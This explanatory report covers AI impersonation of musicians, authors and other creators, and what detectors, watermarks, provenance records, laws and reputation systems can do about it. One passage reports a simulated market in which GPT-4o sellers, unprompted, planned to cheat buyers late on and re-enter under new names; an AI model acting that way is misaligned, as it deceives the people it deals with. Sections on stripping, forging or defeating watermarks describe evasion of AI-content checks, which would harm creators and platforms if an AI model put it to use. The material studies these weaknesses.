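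Style imitation can still harm creators. In 2022 a hobbyist trained an image generator on a few dozen drawings by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and put it online under her name, letting anyone make similar pictures for free. Mengert hadn't agreed to this, and she told the writer Andy Baio that some of the drawings were client work she didn't own. A rule against using her name would have made the model harder to find without changing what it could do. Banning the style itself would threaten human artists, who learn by imitation, and would require marketplaces to decide who invented a style.

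### Deezer's labels

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Its software detected more than 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer labels them, keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and planned to let users remove them from search results by the end of 2026.

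Listeners rarely find these songs. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, mostly plays by bots or hired accounts to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, real people playing AI tracks account for roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Part of the reason must be that Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations, so the figures don't show how much AI music people would play if Deezer promoted it.

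Listeners also need help to recognise AI-generated music. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, people guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time, so the result is less bad than it sounds. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a newer and more informative finding. In it, 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data showed that 57% did. If the two groups are comparable, at least 31% have AI music without suspecting it.

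Deezer's October announcement gives no error rate for its detector. In a 2025 paper, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Darius Afchar, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal and Romain Hennequin reported 99.8% accuracy. They trained the software on real recordings and on copies passed through the compression stage of an AI music system, so it learned the traces such systems leave in the sound. They warned against relying too heavily on the score, because altering the audio or using an unfamiliar generator could defeat the detector. Deezer says the detector has since become better at spotting music from generators it wasn't trained on.

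If the deployed software wrongly labels 0.2% of human tracks as AI, and about 90,000 human tracks arrive each day, it would mislabel 180 a day, or about 66,000 a year. Only about one label in 500 would be wrong, because AI tracks make up about half of what the detector examines, a larger share than bought reviews make up of all reviews. But a mislabeled track would lose every recommendation, which may bring an unknown musician most of their audience. Deezer doesn't seem to have published how many artists have contested a label or won.

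Distributors can also mistake human-made tracks for AI, with harsher results. In October 2026, during a lawsuit by Universal, DistroKid began pulling certain tracks from streaming services. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asks how many of them were not AI.

An AI label doesn't show whether a song is an impersonation. An authorised duet with a singer's digital voice may warrant the label, and an impostor can avoid it by hiring a human soundalike. Deezer's tool checks for fully AI-generated music, so it may miss a real performance in which software has replaced only the voice.

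### Why cutting off the money may matter more

When Deezer detects manipulated streams, it leaves them out of the royalty calculation. This targets the reason most of the tracks exist, which is to collect royalties on fake plays. Suppose a cheat uploads a song and uses bots to play it 2,000 times a year, earning $10 at half a cent a play. If the platform deletes the song after three months, the cheat keeps $2.50 and uploads another. The new song costs almost nothing to generate and little to distribute, since some distributors charge a flat annual fee for unlimited songs. If the platform instead refuses to pay for bot plays, neither the song nor its replacements earn anything, however long they stay up.

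In September 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collect payment for the plays. According to the indictment, Smith had calculated that 1,040 accounts playing about 636 songs each per day would bring in more than $1.2 million a year. He allegedly needed thousands of songs to spread the plays over, because a billion plays of one track would look suspicious.

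Deezer does not withhold payment from tracks just because they are AI-generated, and says that removing or demonetising them needs "careful consideration". That caution is sensible, because a general ban on payment would cost honest musicians money whenever a detector wrongly flagged their work, while a ban aimed at fake plays doesn't depend on how the song was made. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer*, reports the company's July 2026 plan to remove tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months.

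Demonetising is a limited remedy for impersonation. It would have taken away the impostor's income from *Orca* but left Portman's fans with a false album on her page. Victims of the MrBeast advertisement paid the scammers directly, so there was no royalty to withhold. In cases like these, platforms have to remove the fake quickly.

### Who has to look

Sony Music had asked platforms to remove more than 260,000 AI songs imitating its artists by October 2026, nearly twice the number it gave in March, according to Technopolis News' *Spotify abre a todos os artistas sua ferramenta contra deepfakes* (2026). The increase averages roughly 600 songs a day. Aristegui Noticias' *Sony busca retirar 260 mil canciones que imitan artistas con IA* (2026) names Harry Styles, Adele, Britney Spears, Queen and Michael Jackson among the artists cloned. The total counts removal requests rather than fakes, but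 it shows how much searching the current rules expect rights owners to do.

A folk singer has no department to do this. Portman and Friedman each learned of the fakes from a member of their audience, and an artist with fewer fans might never find out. Little-known creators each attract fewer impostors, but AI makes them worth targeting, because a fake album costs the same to generate under an obscure singer's name as under Adele's and is much less likely to bring a legal threat. Fans who notice a fake can do little about it. When a listener posting as Daedalus_Isnt_Dead reported a series of albums under false artist names on Spotify's forum, staff told the listener to send customer support links to every affected profile. Only the artist or their representatives can make a formal claim over a cloned voice.

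Music distributors see the account, the payment details and every name the account has used, so they could spot someone who releases music as forty different singers. They also collect fees from that person. Outsiders know little about how many AI songs distributors handle. Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, describes how Universal and Sony tried to make the distributor DistroKid disclose the figures for use in their case against the AI music generator Suno.

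### The law on voices and faces

The United States has no general federal right to one's own voice or face, but many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to commercial use of their identity. The singer Bette Midler won a leading case in 1988, after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. Tennessee extended its law to AI voice imitations in 2024. In 2025, a federal judge let two voice actors pursue claims under New York law against the company Lovo for allegedly cloning their voices, but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims.

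These rights are much harder to use against a platform than against the impostor, mainly because of Section 230. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether its exception for intellectual property covers a state right of publicity. The appeals court covering Pennsylvania said in 2021 that it does, while the one covering California has limited the exception to federal rights. A musician's chances of making a platform pay may therefore depend on where the case is heard.

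The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Under its 2025 version, platforms that removed a copy after a valid notice would be protected from liability, and some would also have to block further uploads of the same file. Parody, news and documentary uses would be exempt. YouTube supports the bill, which would suit it because it already runs a notice system. As with copyright notices, there would be a risk that platforms remove too much. Some performers have filed trademarks based on their voices, according to 98.1 JJR's *Sony Music Seeks Removal of 260,000 AI Deepfakes*, though this is easier for established performers than for new ones.

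No current proposal for a digital replica law protects artistic style. The US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in July 2024 but advised against covering style.

The EU has no single right of likeness either. Its AI Act requires businesses that publish deepfakes to disclose them, but doesn't let the imitated person block them. National laws offer more protection. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos. The court treated the sum as the licence fee Lehmann could have charged. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed extending its copyright law to protect ordinary people as well as performers against realistic digital imitations.

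## Can provenance records and watermarks stop impersonation?

Complaints and lawsuits over a fake song or video start only after someone notices it. AI companies and software makers promote two ways to establish a file's origin sooner. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that gives its origin and editing history. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to its output so that a detector can recognise it later. Both help platforms identify AI output from companies that cooperate. But an impostor can use a tool that adds neither a record nor a watermark, and neither method shows whether the creator whose name or face appears on a work agreed to it.

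### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the technical details.

1. The program writes a list of statements called assertions. These can cover which program made the file, what edits the illustrator made and whether any part came from an AI generator.
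2. It calculates a hash of the drawing, which is a short number computed from the file's bytes. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash. The program adds the hash to the assertions, which ties the record to this drawing and no other.
3. It bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
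4. It attaches all this to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.
5. When someone opens the file in a checking tool, the tool recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, it displays the assertions and the signer's name.

The signer of a provenance record is normally the company that made the software or the camera, so a signature by Adobe would show that someone used an Adobe program. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an optional statement that lets a person prove they control a digital identity and give their role in making the file. Without something like it, the illustrator's name in a record is only text that someone entered.

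A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the statements in a provenance record are true. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the service that issues credentials for its cameras, after a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign an image it had not captured. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had already issued.

Platforms usually compress uploaded pictures and videos, which changes nearly every byte, so the hash in the record no longer matches. Many also discard all the attached data. A platform can prevent the loss by checking the record when the file arrives, then showing viewers a label or signing a new record for the compressed copy. If it does neither, a file that arrived with a valid record looks the same as one that never had a record.

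C2PA has a backup for this problem, which the US National Security Agency and its partners describe in *Content Credentials* (2025). A watermark or a fingerprint of the picture lets a checker find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains that a hash identifies the exact file, so it stops matching after any change, whereas a fingerprint tolerates moderate changes because it depends on how the picture looks. With a fingerprint, the checker has to judge whether two pictures are similar enough, and it can be wrong.

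### Do platforms keep and show the records?

In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file carried a record that read "Created using Generative AI". It posted the video on eight social media platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, though it made the notice hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025).

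Larger tests had results similar to those from the single video. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

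| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | roughly 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved in five months. But the test was easy, because the companies that made the generators and the platforms that received the files had all promised to help identify AI content. Someone impersonating a creator would not limit themselves to those companies' generators. The test also covered no marketplace, bookshop or music service, so it does not show whether Amazon or Etsy would keep a provenance record attached to a seller's picture.

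Some failures have a simple technical cause. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's image generator records AI use in a different part of the file from OpenAI's and Google's, which use C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't check that part of the file. Platforms could easily fix this by reading both fields. Indicator also found that the result could depend on the device used to upload the image.

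### How a text watermark works

A review typed or pasted into a web form has no file to carry a provenance record, so any watermark has to be in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to do this. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Before each choice, the software uses a key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and the rest, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists keep changing, so a reader sees no pattern.

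A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Let T be the number of tokens, g the number from the green list and γ the share that would be green in unmarked text. Then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the average count expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually falls from that average. In the paper's example, γ is 0.25 and a marked passage of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones, compared with an expected 9 in an unmarked passage. This gives a z above 7, which would almost never happen by chance.

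If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), a text of 100 tokens with 70 green ones has z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4. About 0.004% of unmarked texts would have a count that high by chance. A text of 25 tokens with 18 green ones has a slightly larger green share, but z is only (18 − 12.5) / 2.5 = 2.2, and about 2.2% of unmarked texts would have a count that high by chance. The green share varies more in short texts, just as 70% heads is much more likely in ten coin tosses than in a thousand.

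Google Maps published more than a billion reviews in 2025. If people had written all of them without AI, and each was 100 tokens long, a watermark detector that flagged reviews with at least 70 green tokens would wrongly flag about 39,000. If each was 25 tokens long and the threshold was 18 green tokens, it would wrongly flag about 22 million.

A stricter cut-off reduces these mistakes but misses more watermarked reviews. The table below assumes that the watermark makes 70% of tokens green on average. It also treats tokens as independent, which makes detection look more reliable than it is, because real writing repeats itself.

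| Length of text | Green tokens needed for a flag | Unmarked texts flagged, per billion | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 18 | about 22 million | 51% |
| 40 tokens | 35 | about 700 | 1% |
| 100 tokens | 70 | about 39,000 | 55% |
| 400 tokens | 260 | about 1 | 99% |

The 40-token row is closest to a typical review, which is about 30 words long. A detector strict enough to raise only 700 false alarms in a billion would miss 99% of marked reviews of that length. At 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, the same method works very well. Text watermarks therefore suit e-books much better than reviews.

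### The text watermarks now in use

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When "overcast" and "grey" are about equally suitable, a model would normally pick one using a random number. The watermark instead derives that number from a secret key and the few words before, and a detector checks whether the choices in a text fit the key. The method doesn't use a list of favoured words, and Anthropic reports no effect on quality. It can't mark text where only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*.

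OpenAI released a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026, China Science Daily) reports tests on psychology texts in which the detector, set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, caught about 95% of marked 400-token passages and about 80% of marked 200-token passages. OpenAI did not aim for the strongest possible signal because a stronger one leaves the model less freedom in its wording.

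Editing quickly weakens the watermark. In another of OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. The watermark's effect on each word depends on the words before it, so changing one word can also spoil the evidence from the words that follow. Ordinary revision could have this effect even when the writer isn't trying to hide the use of AI.

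The newest of these systems comes from the French company Mistral. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with 0.1% of unmarked texts flagged. That is a tenth of the false positive rate in OpenAI's setting, but it would still wrongly flag a million out of a billion unmarked reviews.

Marketplaces mostly can't use these detectors. OpenAI offers its detector to vetted researchers and professional organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and schools among the groups that may apply, plus some companies that need to check their own Claude output, but not shops that want to screen other people's reviews. Google says its detector for developers can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no, which is a sensible result for a short review but doesn't help a shop decide what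 to do with it.

Each detector also recognises only its own company's key, so a marketplace would need several. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 9.6% of human reviews would be flagged by at least one detector.

Watermarks also don't cover all AI-written text. OpenAI is marking ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, and businesses that connect to its models directly can choose whether to turn the watermark on (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). A review broker in Singapore would therefore not normally produce marked text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

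Like other AI-text detectors, a watermark can identify machine writing but can't show whether a review is fake. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could end up with AI-marked text. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves little or no mark, since nearly all the words are still the writer's. A translation carries a full mark because Claude chooses every word, so an honest review that a traveller translates with Claude would carry the same mark as an invented one. Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that OpenAI had earlier held back from text watermarking partly because it could stigmatise non-native English speakers.

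Outsiders may also be able to forge a watermark. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev attacked leading text watermarks of the time. For under $50, they could add a model's watermark to text it had not written or remove it from text it had, with an average success rate above 80%. The companies' current systems are newer and may resist these attacks better. But if forgery is still possible and a marketplace removes every marked book, a malicious rival could get an honest author's work taken down.

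### Watermarks in pictures and sound

Pictures and recordings have far more room for a watermark than a 30-word review, because a photograph has millions of pixels and software can alter many of them slightly without anyone noticing. Google's SynthID marks images, audio and video from Google's AI tools this way. OpenAI has adopted SynthID too, alongside C2PA records. OpenAI explains that a record can hold more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot (techyes, *OpenAI SynthID content credentials C2PA expansion*, 2026). This is the best argument for using both, since an impostor who copies a picture from one site to another may accidentally destroy the record but leave the watermark intact.

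The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reviewed the public detectors that large companies offered by the summer of 2026. SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image, and the EBU warns that heavy compression or editing can also defeat it. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal. Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. Neither test provides a failure rate, but cropping is one of the most common edits people make to pictures.

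Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran a broader test of 13 companies that make AI generators in August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them had no dedicated public detector, and that only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. A platform that relied on these tools would miss some marked fakes even when nobody had tried to hide them.

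Watermarks are less likely to survive deliberate removal. At a 2024 competition linked to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, teams tried to remove invisible watermarks from images without visibly damaging them, and the winning team removed 95.7% of the marks. In *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarking schemes against 22 types of distortion and attack, and none of them withstood all 22. These experiments used published academic schemes, so they don't give a survival rate for SynthID.

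Few impostors have the skills of a competition winner, and many won't bother to remove a watermark. Watermarks should therefore catch a lot of careless bulk fraud, but they are a much weaker defence against someone who wants to imitate a particular singer and has a financial reason to take care.

### The four acts of impersonation

The table below shows what a platform would learn about each act of impersonation if a watermark or a record survived in the file.

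| Act | What the platform could learn | What it would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading to a creator's page | Which generator or program made the song | Whether the artist released it |
| Selling under a creator's name | Whether AI wrote much of the book | Whether the named author published it |
| Cloning a voice or face | Whether a particular generator made or altered the clip | Whether the person agreed |
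| Imitating a style | Whether AI made the picture | Whether imitating the style broke any rule |

Watermarks alone would not have stopped *Orca*, a fake album released under Emily Portman's name in 2025. Spotify accepts AI music, so a watermark on every song would not have given it a reason to reject the album, and it would still have had to ask Portman whether the album was hers.

The fake books sold under Jane Friedman's name are a better case for text watermarks, because a book is long enough for reliable detection. A watermark could expose people who lie when Amazon asks whether AI wrote their book. But if Friedman herself published a book written with AI and disclosed it, that book would carry the same mark.

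Watermarks could help most with cloned faces. YouTube's likeness detection could also check each match for a generator's watermark and put the AI-made videos above the genuine clips in the creator's list. Scams like the fake MrBeast advertisement would then be easier to spot. Authorised AI clips would also move up the list, so the creator would still have to decide which videos were impersonations. A watermark would have added nothing to the Ansel Adams imitations, because the seller had already labelled them as AI.

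A missing mark proves nothing, because the file may be genuine, come from an older model, have lost its record in a screenshot, or feature a human soundalike. Open models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem permanent. Google's instructions for SynthID-Text show that the developer who runs a model turns the watermark on with a setting. Someone running a copy at home can leave it off, and no law or company can add a mark afterwards.

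### Why a missing code works for perfume

Amazon can block a perfume that arrives without a Transparency code because the brand has promised to label every bottle it makes. Nobody has made a similar promise about songs by Emily Portman or videos of MrBeast, so a platform can't tell from a missing mark whether a file is genuine.

Creators and platforms could adopt the same rule. A musician would register a public key with a streaming service and sign each new recording with the matching private key. The service would then hold back any release under that name without a valid signature. It wouldn't matter whether a song was recorded or generated by a commercial or open model, because the service would check for the musician's permission. C2PA's optional identity statement could carry the signature. This is the strongest case for using provenance records against impersonation, but it depends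 on platforms refusing unsigned files, which the C2PA standard doesn't require.

Spotify's stricter optional setting already comes close, but it relies on an artist key that musicians share with their distributors. A signature on each recording would be safer because the artist would never have to send the private key to a distributor.

The rule would create problems for musicians that perfume makers don't face. Musicians lose passwords, change distributors and record with other people, so a service that waited for a missing signature could delay an honest release. A band that has split up may have nobody left to sign. The system would also protect only the registered name on the services that check it, so an impostor could still use a slightly different spelling or a social media site. For an artist with a few releases a year and a loyal audience, the protection seems worth these drawbacks.

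### Certificates for human-made work

Creators can certify that a person made their work, as an alternative to marking AI output. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark. An author signs a licence agreement stating that a human wrote the book, apart from minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. The author may then use the Guild's trademarked logo, and readers can look the book up in a public database.

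The scheme relies on the author's word. Its best feature is that an identifiable person makes a promise and risks a dispute with the Guild and public embarrassment if they lie. A forged logo also gives the Guild grounds for a trademark complaint, which Friedman didn't have when Amazon asked her for a trademark registration. An impostor can avoid these risks by leaving the logo off, since most genuine books don't carry it either.

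Photographers can get stronger evidence, because a camera that supports C2PA can sign pictures as it takes them. Nikon's trouble shows that this signing can go wrong, but a signed original is much harder to produce than a signed promise. No device can record that a novelist thought of a sentence unaided. Musicians fall in between, since a studio session leaves separate recordings of each instrument and several abandoned takes.

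Provenance records may be most useful to honest people whom a detector has wrongly flagged. A musician whose track loses recommendations because Deezer's software labels it as AI could send the session files with their signed records. Platforms would have to accept this evidence as a reason to review the label, but not treat its absence as suspicious, because poorer and older artists are less likely to have it.

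Detailed records also threaten privacy. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to journalists anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name and email address when she installed it, so the file might expose her even though she never used AI. Authors who publish under a pseudonym face the same risk. A safer design would let a platform confirm that the same person signed two files without revealing who that person is.

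### Who has to mark, and who has to check

Until 2026, companies marked AI output mostly by choice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of AI generators to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. This took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December, which was this week.

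The Act also requires clear labels on deepfakes and on some published AI text. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces a voluntary code of practical steps for meeting these duties. About 190 organisations have signed it, according to Anthropic. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that the duty to mark text has an exception for "very short text". Many product reviews may fall under this exception, which is reasonable given the arithmetic above.

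California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Its marking duties cover images, video and audio but not text, so they don't apply to fake reviews or e-books. The legislature amended the Act on 30 September through Senate Bill 1000 (CalMatters, 2026). The Act now covers any generator that the Californian public can use, not only those with more than a million monthly users.

Where technically feasible, providers must embed a hidden disclosure that records the company, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The experiments on watermark removal suggest few companies can guarantee this. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for their own marks, but they no longer have to offer users an optional visible label.

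Breaking the Act can cost $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A single violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is trivial for Google but serious for a small developer.

From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download must also not knowingly provide ones that omit the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). This rule addresses open models directly, but it can't recall copies already downloaded, and a site outside California's reach may ignore it. From the same date, the *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature) requires large online platforms to detect provenance data in the content they distribute. Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028.

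The platform rule could improve the results that Indicator measured, because large platforms will have to read the records. However, the Act defines a large online platform as a social media, file-sharing or mass messaging service, or a search engine, with more than two million monthly users. YouTube and TikTok should qualify. The definition doesn't list marketplaces, bookshops or music streaming, so Amazon, Etsy and Spotify can probably keep ignoring the records in the files that sellers and distributors send them.

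## Do reputation systems hold up when text and accounts are cheap?

When a platform can't tell where a review or a song came from, it can still judge the account that posted it. A reputation is the public record of how an account has behaved, usually shown as star ratings, a count of sales or a joining date. AI can now write much of that record. But a reputation deters cheating only if cheaters lose more by ruining it than by replacing it, so how easily they can get a new account matters more than how easily they can generate text. Creators have a further problem because an impostor can use a creator's name instead of inventing a new one.

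### How a reputation makes honesty pay

Suppose a seller makes one sale a week, earning $4 for shipping the good product described in the listing or $6 for shipping a poor one instead. Without ratings, the seller earns more by cheating every time. If buyers can see a bad rating and avoid that seller afterwards, cheating earns $6 once, while honesty earns $200 over 50 weeks.

This works only if the seller can't start again. A cheat who opens a free new account after each bad rating earns $6 every week, or $300 over the same period.

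An entry deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating again. The marketplace takes a sum D from each new account, keeps it if it catches the seller cheating, and otherwise returns it when the seller leaves. If the marketplace catches a share p of dishonest sales, a cheat earns an average of 6 − pD dollars a week, so honesty pays better once pD exceeds $2. The deposit must therefore be more than $2 if the marketplace catches every dishonest sale, and more than $8 if it catches a quarter of them.

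If the marketplace wrongly keeps the deposit on a share f of honest sales, the deposit must be larger, and the condition becomes (p − f)D > 2. With p at 25% and f at 5%, the deposit has to exceed $10, and an honest seller loses about 50 cents of every $4 earned. Because ratings arrive late, a new seller could also ship 100 poor items on the first day and collect $600 before the first complaint, so the deposit has to cover each item or grow with sales.

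The $4 and $6 margins come from a simulated market that Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, played every buyer and seller. With ratings alone, all the sellers planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new name. Nobody had told them to do either. In a second version, sellers could back a listing with an $8 deposit, which a deceived buyer could claim for a $1 fee. The counterfeit share of sales fell from about 13% to 3%.

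The simulation made deposits look more effective than they would be in practice, because every claim got a correct verdict. It also had only five runs per version, and deposits made little difference to cheating when the sellers believed they were in a price war. The plan to cheat at the end is realistic, though. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

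### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when new names are free. Strangers meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

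When players can't change their names, everyone can cooperate because players punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. This fails if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove that a large market can then do no better than to make newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players sometimes take advantage of them. Newcomers accept this because an established name is worth having.

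If a share α of players leaves each round, the dues cut the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). When a tenth leave each round, established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of the meetings between them, and the average payoff falls to about 0.95. The average loss is only about 5%, but newcomers bear it at the start, when they are least able to absorb it.

In a large market, someone has always cheated, if only by accident, so a gentler rule that distrusts newcomers only after someone cheats would still distrust them. The disadvantage newcomers face also can't be much smaller, because an established player would then gain by cheating and returning under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick note that new eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller ships.

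A non-refundable entry fee has a different flaw, which is that a fee high enough to deter rich cheaters can keep poorer people out. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market in which a dollar matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to the others. Cheating once gains a player one unit, so a fee has to be about 100 to deter the rich. The poor expect to gain only about ten units from taking part, so they stay away. Similarly, a fee that would deter a review broker with 100 clients could keep out a student who sells a few prints.

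AI increases newcomers' dues if it raises the share of newcomers who cheat. Suppose an honest newcomer's product is worth $4 more to a buyer than its price, and a fake sold at the same price is worth $4 less. Buyers should buy from newcomers as long as fewer than half of them sell fakes. Once the share passes half, honest newcomers can't sell at that price, however good their work is.

### Ratings that keep rising

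Another weakness is that nearly all established sellers have excellent ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) cites a finding by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback and that a seller with 98.2% was in the bottom tenth.

One reason is that disappointed buyers often say nothing, as Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) point out in *Learning from Online Ratings*. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, so silence counted against the seller. A seller with 1,000 sales, 600 positive ratings and three negative ones would display a score of 99.5% but get 60% on this measure, which buyers didn't see. In an experiment, eBay moved sellers with high hidden scores up the search results for a random group of buyers. Those buyers were more likely than others to return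 and buy again. Because the group was random, this is good evidence that the hidden measure contained information missing from the public score.

Filippas and colleagues studied a site where employers hire freelancers for remote work. The share of workers receiving the top rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. They checked whether the work had improved by training software on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comments, then applying it to later reviews. More than half of the rise came from employers lowering their standards.

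The site also collected private ratings, which it didn't show to workers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% still gave that worker four stars or more in public. When the site began publishing the private ratings in anonymous batches, they began to rise too, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers apparently didn't want to harm someone's livelihood. Filippas and colleagues suspect that the effect is weaker on impersonal sites such as Amazon, where buyers never deal with a product's maker.

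Rewards for top scores can cause the same problem. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models a market in which sellers can pay to raise their scores and buyers know it. As the bonus for a top rating grows, nearly every seller displays the top score, so it no longer helps buyers choose. Sceptical buyers can't recover the differences that the manipulation has erased.

Scores can still be useful when most of them are high. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) argues that a reader who knows how the scale has shifted may lose no information when scores bunch together, but a fixed rule such as "four stars or better" stops working. For example, a buyer who knows that 98.2% is a poor score on eBay can still use it.

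Rating inflation also makes attacks easier. If a product has 20 five-star reviews, a single malicious one-star review cuts its average to 4.8, which may put it below most of its rivals. AI can write that review in seconds, though on Amazon the attacker would still have to buy the product to get the verified label.

### What an attacker still has to pay for

Requiring a verified purchase is the defence researchers most often recommend against AI-written reviews. It makes the attacker pay for the product, the marketplace's fees and an account that can place an order. In the earlier example of a $33 product, that came to about $19 a review, so 1,000 fake reviews would cost about $19,000. On a site where anyone can post, 1,000 reviews at 50 cents each would cost $500. Meng and colleagues are therefore right that purchase verification protects against mechanised fraud.

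Verification does much less against recruited buyers, who purchase the product and are then reimbursed. Overgoor and colleagues estimated that about one in eight verified five-star reviews on Amazon belonged to patterns that look like recruitment. The verified label doesn't show whether the buyer was reimbursed. If marketplaces treat it as proof that a review is honest, they make recruited reviews more valuable.

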